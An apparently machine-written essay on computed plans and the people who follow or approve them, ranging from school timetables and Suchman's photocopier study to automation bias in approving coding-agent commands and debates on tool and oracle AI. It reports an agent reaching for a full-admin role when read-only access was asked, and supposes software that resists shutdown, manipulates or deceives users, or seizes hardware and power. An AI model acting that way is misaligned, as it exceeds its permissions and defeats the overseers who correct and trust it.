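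Ellen Goodman, a law professor, argued in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that families should have been able to experiment with the model before the announcement and to challenge its results afterwards. Goodman thought families might then have put stability ahead of change, but that a more stable timetable would have been less equitable. The protest therefore showed that the plan gave too little weight to something many families cared about, but not how much weight it should have had. Protesters are also not a random sample of the people affected.

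The routing plan met no comparable resistance, perhaps because students' rides stayed about the same length and the district phased in the savings. But a new start time needed the cooperation of thousands of families, who could see beforehand how it would affect them. The owner of a television translator had no similar way to stop the spectrum auction after a SATFC verdict.

### Letting officials explore the options

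Delarue and Martin later worked on school times in San Francisco with Zhen Lian. Delarue told UVA Darden that this time they looked for timetables that were "good enough" and would not greatly increase the cost of buses. A simpler estimate of transport costs let them produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Officials used a spreadsheet to add requirements and compare the results themselves, so when a timetable looked wrong to them, they could discover a missing requirement before anyone announced the timetable.

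*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that San Francisco changed the times of all 133 of its schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. The better tools may have helped, but circumstances were also more favourable. A new state law required later starts, and families were already expecting new routines because schools had been teaching online during the pandemic.

Families' reaction was mildly positive on average. *Surprise?* (2023), a poster on a survey of families, reports an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. The average was 3.41 among Asian respondents and 2.98 among African American respondents.

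## Studies of people who follow or approve computed plans

The families in Boston could read the new school timetable before it took effect, and they knew enough about their own mornings to object. People who carry out a computed plan often know less about what it will do, or have only seconds to decide. Researchers have recorded how such people adapt plans that don't fit the situation and how they fail to stop dangerous ones.

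### A photocopier with a plan for its user

In the early 1980s, users complained that one of Xerox's large photocopiers was "too complicated". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices. Both she and the users were confused, and she could not work out why from notes alone. She then videotaped first-time users of the same machine with a computerised "expert help system", and analysed the recordings in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985). She encouraged people to work in pairs, because people sharing a task have to tell each other what they think is happening.

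Users first answered the help system's questions about the job, such as whether the document was bound and how many copies they wanted. The system then selected a procedure in which every step had preconditions. Working back from the last step, it searched for a precondition that did not yet hold and displayed the instructions for the step that would satisfy it. If users repeated a job with the document still in place, it skipped the instructions they no longer needed. The program's only information came from the users' answers and a few sensors. A sensor could detect that a cover had closed, but not whether there was a document under it.

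To make two-sided copies of a bound journal, users first had to make a loose-leaf master copy with a part of the machine called the Bound Document Aid. One instruction told them to slide the document cover over the journal. Several pairs overlooked the cover, which was inside the Aid, and shut the whole Aid instead. The Aid had to be open for copying, so the system went back to the instruction for opening it. One pair assumed they had done the last step correctly, because that is usually what it means when another person gives a new instruction. Another pair got out of the same loop when one of them stopped at the word "slide" and looked for something that could slide.

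Other users saw an error where there was none. One pair had asked for five copies and thought something had gone wrong when the machine delivered one. That page was the first page of the master copy, as the designers intended. The sensors had registered nothing unusual, so the system offered no explanation.

The reverse also happened. Two users wanted four copies of a document with several pages but put only the first page in the automatic feeder. The instruction on the screen was to put in all the pages, but Suchman found no sign that they had read it. The sensors registered paper in the feeder, and the machine made four copies of page one. The users then put in page two and expected the machine to start, but the program could not continue until someone emptied the feeder.

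One pair managed to correct the system's description of their problem. They wanted to reuse a master copy they had already made, but the program started on a new one because their answers still described a bound document. They tried opening and shutting the Aid, hoping the program would register the step as done. Suchman notes that this would have worked if they had also moved the document cover. Then they realised the pages they now held were loose, changed the answer about binding to "no" and carried on.

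Suchman chose tasks known to cause trouble and did not count how often each problem occurred. The recordings therefore show how such errors arise and how people recover from them, but not how common they are.

### Do plans determine what people do?

Suchman concludes that plans do not determine the course of people's actions or adequately describe it afterwards. She compares a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller can see it, and a plan can leave out most of the details for the same reason. People use the plan along with other resources, such as the machine in front of them and the result of the last step. In an earlier study of office procedures, Suchman (1983) called trying to make such instructions complete "an endless task".

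Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defended planning against an example from Suchman's 1987 book, in which a canoeist plans a route through rapids but, once in the water, abandons the plan and relies on skill. They answered that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to attempt the rapids. They also objected to her idea of a plan as a fixed sequence of actions. In their view, a plan is a strategy that uses current information to select each action, and a good one includes ways to recover from mistakes. They agreed that planning without any feedback does not work.

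Part of this dispute is about the word "plan". A SAT solver answers a classical planning problem with a fixed sequence of actions. Vera and Simon were defending something closer to the conditional plans that Rintanen encoded. But the copier's help system was also a strategy in their sense, since it chose each instruction based on the current state and could recover when a user undid a step. It failed when situations that needed different instructions produced the same sensor readings. A strategy can respond only to differences that its designer has provided for and its executor can detect. The copier's users could detect many more differences than the program could, which is how some of them got past these failures.

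### Directions that leave almost everything out

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) distinguish two ways of using a plan. If a plan is a *program*, a simple executor performs each step without interpreting it, so the planner has to spell out every detail and foresee every disturbance. If a plan is a *communication*, like directions given to a stranger, the user works out what it means in their surroundings.

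Their example is a walk of about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. They gave three people who did not know the area a single sentence of directions: left out of the door, down to the end of the street, straight over Essex, left up the hill, then the first right. Essex Street had no sign at that crossing. A fence forced walkers to turn briefly the wrong way, and they could have mistaken a car park entrance for the first right. All three found the station without difficulty.

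Agre and Chapman also recorded pairs of people playing arcade games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left immediately. The second player might first wait for a doorway or deal with a monster on the right. If there was no left turn and an obvious right one, the second player might turn right, assuming the first had said the wrong word. The first player did not regard any of this as disobedience.

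The same researchers had built Pengi, a program that played an arcade game by responding to what was on the screen, without making plans. Matthew Ginsberg objected to such programs. In Chapman's summary, he argued that a "universal plan", which fixes a response to every possible situation in advance, becomes too large to be feasible, and he thought Pengi had a similar problem. For a problem with 100 true-or-false facts, the table of responses would need about 10³⁰ entries. The people looking for the subway worked out their responses on the way without such a table, using years of experience with streets.

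Three people on one route are very little evidence, and the person who gave the directions knew the route and could judge what a stranger would work out, whereas a solver makes no such judgement about what to include. But the distinction between a program and a communication is useful for any plan that a person carries out. Suppose the truck driver with the plan "load, drive, unload" reaches the closed bridge. The plan has failed if it is a program, but a driver who treats it as a communication will look for another way across.

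Such improvisation can also do damage if the driver doesn't know the reasons for the plan. Suppose one of two vans must always be at the depot, so the solver schedules van B to leave at ten, when van A returns. The driver of van B, who knows the departure time but not the reason for it, finishes loading at half past nine and leaves early. The depot then has no van for half an hour.

### Finding sense in a bad answer

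People's skill at interpreting vague instructions can also make a bad answer look reasonable. Suchman recounts an experiment that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described in 1967. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still found consistent advice in the answers. When one answer contradicted another, they decided the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose.

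Two photocopier users caught in a loop of repeated instructions wondered why the display was telling them to raise the document handler again. The display gave its standard explanation, that raising the handler allowed the user to place the document on the glass. They concluded that their document must be in the wrong position and that the instruction was meant to make them correct it, but the machine could not detect the document's position.

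### How often people approve what a program proposes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestions without checking them properly. Some recent figures on it come from people's use of coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many of these agents ask for permission before each command, so the user sees thousands of small proposals.

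Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its permission requests. Careful reviewers could also approve this many, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. To judge the reviewers, we need to know how often they reject dangerous commands.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a special test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated classifier that decides which actions to block:

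| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers caught six, or about 5%, so they were no better at noticing these than dangerous commands in general. Using both would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

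Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue or habit is a likely explanation. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If Anthropic did not choose the timing at random, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

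The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary use. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the classifier would block safe ones. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests for approval with the classifier. But the gap is so large that moderate flaws in the experiment probably don't explain all of it.

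Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern, but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users also choose to skip approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such behaviour to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

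A user can also approve a harmful plan from an ordinary solver. Some package managers, which install software together with everything it depends on, use a SAT solver to find a compatible set of versions. Suppose a user asks for a game that needs an older version of a library than the desktop does, and the only solution removes the whole desktop. The package manager lists the 80 packages it will delete and asks for confirmation. The user has confirmed hundreds of harmless lists before, and agrees. The solver's answer satisfies every rule about versions and does what the user requested. To know to reject it, the user would have had to recognise the desktop among 80 technical names.

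### When people notice that a plan is wrong

Anthropic's experiment directly compared only one condition, the number of requests a tester had already seen. Other explanations for why people repair some plans and approve others unchanged are more tentative because they rely on comparisons between very different studies.

Time probably matters, because the copier's users had one job to finish and could spend minutes on a puzzling instruction. Users of coding agents may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, often in the middle of other work, and each one delays them. The copier's users also had to deal with a bad instruction before the machine would produce their copies. A bad command may run without any visible problem, so the person who approved it has no reason to reconsider.

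People who follow or approve a plan benefit more from specific information that the planner lacks than from general expertise. The testers who approved 910 dangerous commands were professionals, so expertise alone is not enough. The subway walkers could see the hill and the fence, and the drivers of the Perseverance rover had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. Someone who approves a shell command often has no such extra information, and may know less about the state of the computer than the agent does.

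People can repair a plan more easily when its steps are reversible. Some of the copier's users understood an instruction only after carrying it out, and someone who takes a wrong turn on the way to the subway can walk back. Deleting a database may be irreversible, so the person has to find the mistake by reading the command before it runs. Vera and Simon argue that planning matters most where it is hard to recover from errors. Pilots, for example, practise in simulators so that they have strategies ready before a real flight. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

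A readable proposal seems to help too. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the whole plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans are easier to relate to what the user wants, but they also appear less often and leave more room for differences of taste. Many of the rejected plans may have been safe ones that the user didn't like, so the 39% figure doesn't measure the share of bad plans that people catch.

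A plan that is easy to read may still leave out the dangerous part. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role that gave full administrative control of the account. A classifier blocked the action. If Claude had first presented a plan with the step "set up billing access", that step would have looked like what the user had asked for. To notice the problem, a person would have had to read the command itself and know what the role allowed.

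## Is a solver that reasons about the world an agent?

When a driver follows a computed plan, the person who wrote the description, the solver and the driver all contribute to the result. It isn't obvious which of them, if any, is an agent, which is roughly a system that chooses its actions for their effects. In 2019 several AI safety researchers argued online about whether a SAT solver could be an agent. The truck planner is simple enough that we can test their positions on it.

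### Solving problems and changing the world

*Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of the word. An optimiser can be a system that solves a formally stated problem, such as a SAT or linear programming solver. It can also be a system that pushes its environment in a certain direction, as people do. Skalse numbers the two senses, but the names *problem optimiser* and *environment optimiser* are easier to remember.

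A system can be one without being the other. If someone connects a linear programming solver to the controls of a simulated world, there is no reason to expect its output to push that world in any particular direction, unless the connection is unusually clever. Conversely, a simple learning program may keep a table with a score for each action in each situation and adjust the scores by trial and error. It will eventually steer its world towards reward, but in Skalse's view it runs no optimisation algorithm inside. (Picking the highest score in a row of the table is arguably a search, though a very short one.)

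A SAT solver can arguably be called an optimiser. Walksat, for example, is designed to reduce the number of false clauses and stops when there are none. This suggests an answer to a commenter on Skalse's post, who objected that a formula has no quantity to raise or lower.

Skalse was criticising a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines powerful problem-solving software that plans its own search and decides to acquire more computers and remove anyone who might interrupt it. Skalse thought Bostrom hadn't explained why such software would act on the world, because a system can run a strong search without selecting its output for its effect on the world.

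### A formula that describes the world

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that the distinction was important but thought it depended on knowledge of the environment, which typical problem optimisers lack. He thought that if someone encoded the dynamics of the world as a SAT formula and used a very powerful solver to find actions that achieve a goal, the solver would look like an environment optimiser.

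Steven Byrnes then asked whether Shah would still say this if the solver found plans but did not execute them. Shah was unsure, but leaned towards calling that solver a problem optimiser. A solver that also acted in the world felt to Shah like both. Byrnes asked because this was roughly the kind of safe AI Byrnes then hoped for, with a model of the world learned from data and a separate search for plans.

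The truck formula is a small version of Shah's thought experiment, and it shows a problem with using knowledge as the criterion. The formula encodes how loading, driving and unloading change the world, but the solver receives only numbered clauses. The same clauses can also describe a circuit, as the example of the vans and the broken ramp showed. If knowledge of the environment made the solver an environment optimiser, then in the same run on the same file, the solver would be an environment optimiser for the dispatcher but not for the electrician. The knowledge seems to be in the table that links numbers to facts, and the solver never receives that table.

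Shah could reply that only small formulas are ambiguous. A formula detailed enough to predict the traffic in a whole city would fit almost nothing else, just as a long coded message usually has only one sensible reading. The solver's input would then have a definite subject. But the solver's output would still have no connection to the city's traffic, which is the case Byrnes asked about.

A reader of the newsletter argued that a SAT solver can be arbitrarily good at solving formulas about our world without acting on it. The reader's example was a brute-force search on an arbitrarily large computer. For the truck problem at horizon 3, such a program would try the 537 million possible assignments of 29 variables until it found the one that satisfies every clause. A faster computer would only find the same assignment sooner.

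This argument works because testing an assignment only means checking clauses. A comment on Skalse's post noted that for some problems, evaluating a candidate might itself set off an environment optimiser. If a program looks for the best trading strategy by trying each one with real money, the search affects the market before it returns an answer.

### Every solver runs on a machine

Another commenter claimed that "every optimizer_1 is an optimizer_2", meaning that every problem optimiser is already an environment optimiser. An algorithm runs only as a physical process in a computer, and that process rearranges the matter around it. On this view, keeping its effects inside the computer is an engineering task that can fail through side effects or because the system's task gradually expands.

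Skalse had anticipated the objection by comparing a computer that solves large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from switching it off. Both change the state of their own circuits, but only the second works to protect itself, and the first might even be the better solver. Someone else in the discussion added that a running computer always changes its surroundings somehow, whereas an environment optimiser systematically brings about a particular state.

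A computer that solves the truck formula also warms the dispatcher's office, but it does so whether the office is hot or cold, because the search does not select for warmth. Such side effects can still be important. In the US spectrum auction, the solver's time-outs could raise payments, but the solver did not run slowly in order to raise them.

A solver can more easily become an agent when it chooses which programs to run on its own hardware. One commenter imagined an AI that looks for whatever program will produce an answer fastest. It might find one that makes the computer emit radio signals to reach a nearby router, break into a bank account and buy more hardware. The commenter suggested scoring programs with a fixed formula for estimating speed instead of predicting how fast they would actually finish. The truck solver doesn't have this problem because it compares assignments instead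 of programs, and the formula it solves has no variable for the computer.

### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* draws a related distinction between two kinds of optimisation, without claiming to define it precisely. Selection searches among candidates for one that scores well, while control steers events as they unfold. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, repeats Demski's example of a heat-seeking missile, which keeps turning towards greater heat. Finding the same target by selection would require something like a device that could teleport you to any point and back, so that you could try each place before choosing.

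A solver can do something similar within a formula by setting Drive₀ to true, reaching a contradiction and undoing the choice. A driver who has crossed the bridge can't fully undo that choice, because driving back doesn't recover the fuel.

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Skalse and colleagues, 2019). He quotes its definition, which counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. This rules out a bottle cap, which keeps water in without searching for anything. Demski accepted that result but objected that the definition also excludes much more powerful systems.

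In a comment on Skalse's post, Demski also said that people often confuse selection with control when they try to improve algorithms. They test a control method in a simulation, where they have direct access to the simulated world, and then make changes that only work with that access. For example, a routing program might try every road in a simulator by resetting the truck after each attempt, which it can't do with a real truck.

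Remote Agent did both, since its planner selected a schedule and its executive controlled the spacecraft while the schedule ran.

### Whose actions the solver chooses

In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger proposed using "optimiser" for a system that searches and "agent" for an optimiser that searches over what its own action should be. Hubinger preferred definitions based on how a system works inside to those based on how it behaves. A drawback is that the learning program with a table of scores might steer its world very effectively and still not be an agent, if looking up a score doesn't count as a search.

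For the truck planner, the answer depends on the word "own". Load, Drive and Unload are the driver's actions, and the solver only outputs values, so it is not an agent by this definition. If the company installs the solver in a self-driving truck, the search is about what the truck itself should do, so the truck is an agent, even though the solver's code and the formula stay the same.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why it can be hard to say which actions are a system's own. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to change. Alexei can affect the game only through the controller, but Emmy has no such clear boundary. If a second Emmy has the same code and experiences, the first may think she controls both or only herself, depending on where she draws the boundary. A delivery company could face a similar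 question if it used the same solver and description at two depots, because any change to the code could then change what the trucks at both depots do.

### A causal test of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that does not require looking inside the system. It defines agents, roughly, as systems whose policy (their rule for what to do in each situation) would change if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would probably set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

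The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, the percentages swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip three times in four.

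The mouse needs a way to learn about the change, such as playing many times. If someone moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, the mouse will still go right, but that doesn't count against it.

A thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy usually doesn't.

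They prove that, under idealised assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals. One assumption is that agents never switch between equally good options without a reason. A solver that makes random choices may violate this assumption. The truck formula has four satisfying assignments at horizon 4, and such a solver may return a different one on each run. Anyone testing it would have to rule out this random variation before treating a new answer as a response to a change in the world.

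### Testing the truck planner

The planner that minimises fuel returns a route over the bridge road, which uses 6 units, rather than the valley road, which uses 8. It returns the valley road if someone changes the description to say that the bridge is closed, but if the real bridge closes and nobody changes the description, the plan stays the same.

The planner could still be an agent even though it doesn't respond to the real closure. A human dispatcher in an office with no windows or telephone would also send the truck to the closed bridge. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually adapt if suitably informed, and we can inform the planner by editing the description it plans from. We can't inform a thermostat that its heater now cools, because it has no input for that information.

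But this treats the plan as the planner's policy. We could instead treat the solver's code as the policy and the description as its input. Then the policy has not adapted, because the code is the same before and after the edit. We can't use the test to choose between these views, because we have to choose the variables before applying it. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes.

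Their procedure also requires a decision to stop responding to changes in the goal once it can no longer affect anything. Suppose the driver decides to ignore all plans, and the customer then moves from address B to address C. Given the new address, the planner still produces a plan for reaching C, although no truck will follow it. The planner fails this condition because the description has no way to represent the driver's refusal. If someone adds the driver's cooperation as a precondition of every action and sets it to false, the planner returns no plan for either address and passes.

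### A planner that checks the road

A *replanning loop* connects the planner to the world. Sensors measure the current state, a program updates the description, the solver finds a plan, and the truck carries out the first action. The cycle then repeats.

Suppose a sensor reports whether the bridge is open. The first plan is to load the package, take the bridge road and unload. The bridge closes during loading. In the next cycle, without anyone editing it by hand, the description shows the package in the truck and the bridge closed, so the solver returns a plan that uses the valley road.

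The table shows which changes lead to a different route for the next delivery. In the last column, roadworks raise the bridge road's real fuel use from 6 units to 9, which makes the valley road the better choice:

| System | Someone changes the description to say the bridge is closed | Only the real bridge closes | Only the real fuel use rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed plan | Same route | Same route | Same route |
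| Planner without sensors | New route | Same route | Same route |
| Loop with a bridge sensor | New route | New route | Same route |
| Loop that also learns fuel use from each trip | New route | New route | New route |

The loop with only a bridge sensor still uses 6 units in its calculations, so it keeps choosing the bridge road. It has the same weakness as the truck that replanned throughout its trip at 110 kilometres per hour. A system can therefore pass the causal test for one kind of change and fail it for another.

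A much simpler device could match the loop's response to a closed bridge with only a stored instruction to take the valley road whenever the sensor detects a closure. The loop has an advantage when several things change at once in a combination nobody planned for, such as both roads closing while a ferry is running. If the description includes the ferry, the solver can find that route without a stored instruction.

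Remote Agent was a loop of this kind. It replanned when the camera would not switch off, but it could not respond to a message about the engine that never reached it.

Under most of the positions in the 2019 dispute, the whole loop would count as an agent or something close to one. It steers packages to their destination under varying conditions, so it is an environment optimiser in Skalse's sense. It uses selection to find each plan and control to carry it out. If the truck is part of the system, the loop also searches over its own actions, as Hubinger's definition requires. The solver inside the loop still receives numbered clauses and returns values.

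### Where to draw the boundary

People can also complete the loop. If a dispatcher listens to traffic reports and updates the description, the planner and dispatcher together respond to a closed bridge, although the planner alone does not.

Looking at a system's parts separately can hide what the whole system does. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action with the highest prediction. Because the critic's only objective is to predict accurately, a diagram that treats it as the sole agent suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues consider this wrong, and a simpler diagram that treats both parts as one agent does show the influence. Similarly, the truck's solver only satisfies clauses and an obedient driver only follows instructions, but together they deliver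 packages to whatever address someone enters.

The boundary can also include the process that produced the system. Hubinger points out that a problem optimiser is unlikely to turn itself into an environment optimiser, but a training process can do so from outside. The truck solver's code stays fixed while it runs, so it could not change in this way then, but a learned planner could if a company retrained it after every delivery and the training rewarded whatever got packages delivered.

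Training data can create a less obvious connection to the world. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users. If the model is built from past users' behaviour, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the predictions, and then the recommendations. A diagram of only the finished system can miss this connection. Similarly, a truck planner without sensors could still adapt to real fuel use if someone regularly updated its description from trip records.

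### Judging an answer without finding the agent

We can work out what a plan would do without deciding what counts as the agent. If the bridge is closed and the driver follows the plan exactly, the truck will stop at the barrier whether we call the solver, the dispatcher or the whole company the agent. SATFC's answers helped determine how much broadcasters were paid in the spectrum auction. To predict those payments, an economist would need to know the auction's rules and how broadcasters would respond, but not whether SATFC was an agent.

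The choice of boundary matters more for predicting what happens when someone interferes. Suppose the police close the bridge to stop a delivery. The closure stops an executor that can only follow a printed plan, but a loop with a bridge sensor sends the truck through the valley. To stop that truck, the police need to know which changes the whole system can detect and which other routes it can use.

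## Arguments about AI that proposes plans but does not carry them out

One way to keep a planner from steering a truck around the police is to have it only propose routes and let a person decide whether to drive them. AI safety researchers have debated this arrangement for much more capable systems since about 2011, under the names *tool AI* and *oracle AI*. Most of their arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual work that people do. The truck planner does one small job, but it already proposes actions that others carry out, so we can use it to test some steps in these arguments.

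### Google Maps as a pattern for safe AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AGI could work like Google Maps. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) quotes the argument at length. Google Maps scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

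Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as both starting by calculating the action that would maximise some quantity. The agent then performs the action, while the tool shows it to the user along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Programmers can separate calculating an action from performing it in most software, so Karnofsky thought they could build AGI as a tool. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but there would be no reason to expect deliberate deception.

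Planning software supports the claim that the steps are separable, since the same solver can serve a dispatcher or a self-driving truck.

Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action, predicts its outcome and keeps the action with the best one. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that most of the difficulty is in the first step. Even Google Maps can't examine every route, so Yudkowsky would start from A*, a standard search method that uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. Some faster versions guarantee only a route close to the best, and which route they return depends on the details of the algorithm.

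For harder problems, a fixed search method may not be enough. Anyone can check a solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the faces, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in at most 20. Yudkowsky concludes that an oracle that beats humanity's best results on such problems must be able to do original research and write its own programs, which makes it much less like Google Maps.

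The history of SAT solvers suggests a limit to Yudkowsky's argument. Solvers became vastly faster because people invented better methods and built them in, so the solvers did not have to invent anything. An oracle can therefore be very strong where people have already done this work. Yudkowsky's argument applies to an oracle that has to solve problems for which nobody has a good method, which are the problems people most want an oracle to solve.

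### Explaining a plan to the person who approves it

Karnofsky's second step, showing the plan to the user, also becomes harder as plans improve. Yudkowsky points out that if someone asks the chess program Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. An oracle might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human reader could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, but many plans can't be tested before they are carried out.

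If the user is required to understand the plan, the system has to choose its explanation by predicting how it will affect the user. Yudkowsky repeats an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system accurately reports that the patient will die soon and nothing can prevent it. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Scoring explanations by their results instead of their accuracy creates a different problem, because the system might then tell the user something false to bring about a high-scoring result.

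The truck planner avoids both problems because its decoder prints every true action variable in order, regardless of who is reading. But a printout of 200 steps may be as hard to follow as Deep Blue's tree, in which case a person or a program has to summarise it. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out a downside that matters to people or present the plan in the most attractive light. Users also check a system less once they trust it, as the experiment with coding agents suggested.

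In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how people might control and use an oracle. Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014). By Gwern's account, Bostrom accepts that some answers are hard to find but easy to check, and that people can check a random sample of the others with more effort. But an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or change the world so that its questions become easier to answer. People could also misuse an oracle that worked perfectly.

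A SAT planner can't manipulate its users in this way, because its formula has no variables for the next question or the person asking it. The risk arises in a system that predicts the effects of its answers and chooses answers based on those predictions.

### The pressure to remove the person

People may also turn a safe tool into an agent. Gwern argues that people who ask for directions want to be at their destination, and the directions are only a substitute. Requiring a person to approve every step also slows the system down. If human checks take half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program could only double the system's speed.

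The pressure to remove the human check depends on the check's share of the total time. Suppose the truck's solver takes one minute, the dispatcher's check ten minutes and the drive three hours. Removing the check shortens the delivery from 191 minutes to 181, or about 5%. If a trading program decides in a millisecond and then waits a second for approval, removing the check makes it about a thousand times faster. Coding agents are closer to the trading program, and many of their users have switched off approval requests.

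A human check can also lose its value as the program improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, but later they picked among its suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. But a chess program has a complete description of the game, so its human partner has no extra facts to contribute. The geologist in the Mars rover example had facts that the planner lacked, and a faster planner would not have supplied them.

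Gwern's other main argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. It can also improve its answers by choosing what to compute, which data to study and which experiments to run. The first part of this argument doesn't show how large the advantage is. The second part groups choices made inside a computer with actions taken outside it. SAT solvers already choose which variable to try and when to restart, and learning from conflicts made the planner LPSAT about 10,000 times faster without any contact with the world. Measuring a truck's real fuel use requires driving it, but a person can do that and enter the figure. The system then learns more slowly but remains a tool.

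### Searching among plans that would work

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. They argue that the danger lies in the search for a plan, regardless of who carries it out.

Wentworth argues that most of the promising plans for curing cancer rely on systems that choose actions by their consequences and acquire resources, because power and resources help with almost any goal. Most ways of acquiring resources are hostile to human values, since those values are complicated and take a lot of information to specify. These plans are dangerous before anyone chooses or carries one out, and an oracle asked for a plan that works will probably return one of them.

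Raemon objects to relying on people to read the plans and reject the bad ones, because they may fail to recognise a bad plan and may have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Wentworth thinks people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable, when acceptable plans are a tiny share of an exponentially large number of possible plans.

The truck planner shows why the share of dangerous plans is not enough to predict what a search will return. Suppose we add an action called Siphon to the domain description, in which the driver steals fuel from a neighbour. The driver can do this at any step without interfering with the delivery. At horizon 10, load, drive and unload can occupy three of the ten steps in 120 ways, and each of the other seven steps can contain a theft or nothing. Of the 15,360 resulting valid plans, only 120, or less than 1%, contain no theft.

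A solver that picked a valid plan at random would almost always return one that included a theft the delivery didn't need, while a solver that minimised the number of actions never would. But if siphoning raised the chance of a successful delivery from 90% to 95%, a solver that maximised the chance of success would include a theft every time. The last solver is the relevant one for Wentworth's argument, because the imagined list also ranks plans by how likely they are to work.

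Someone can delete Siphon from the truck's description or give it a large penalty. Nobody can list every harmful way to cure cancer, so an oracle for that problem would need a more general grasp of what people find acceptable. A language model trained on human writing has learned much of this, so people may need to specify much less than Wentworth supposes. But even if the model can predict which plans people would reject, the search may still return one of them.

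### From chess to the galaxy

In a comment on the dialogue, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with a series of tasks:

- **A:** win a chess game against a grandmaster
- **B:** write a Shakespeare-level poem
- **C:** solve the Riemann hypothesis
- **D:** found a billion-dollar company
- **E:** cure cancer
- **F:** found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- **G:** take over the USA
- **H:** solve the alignment problem
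- **I:** take over the galaxy

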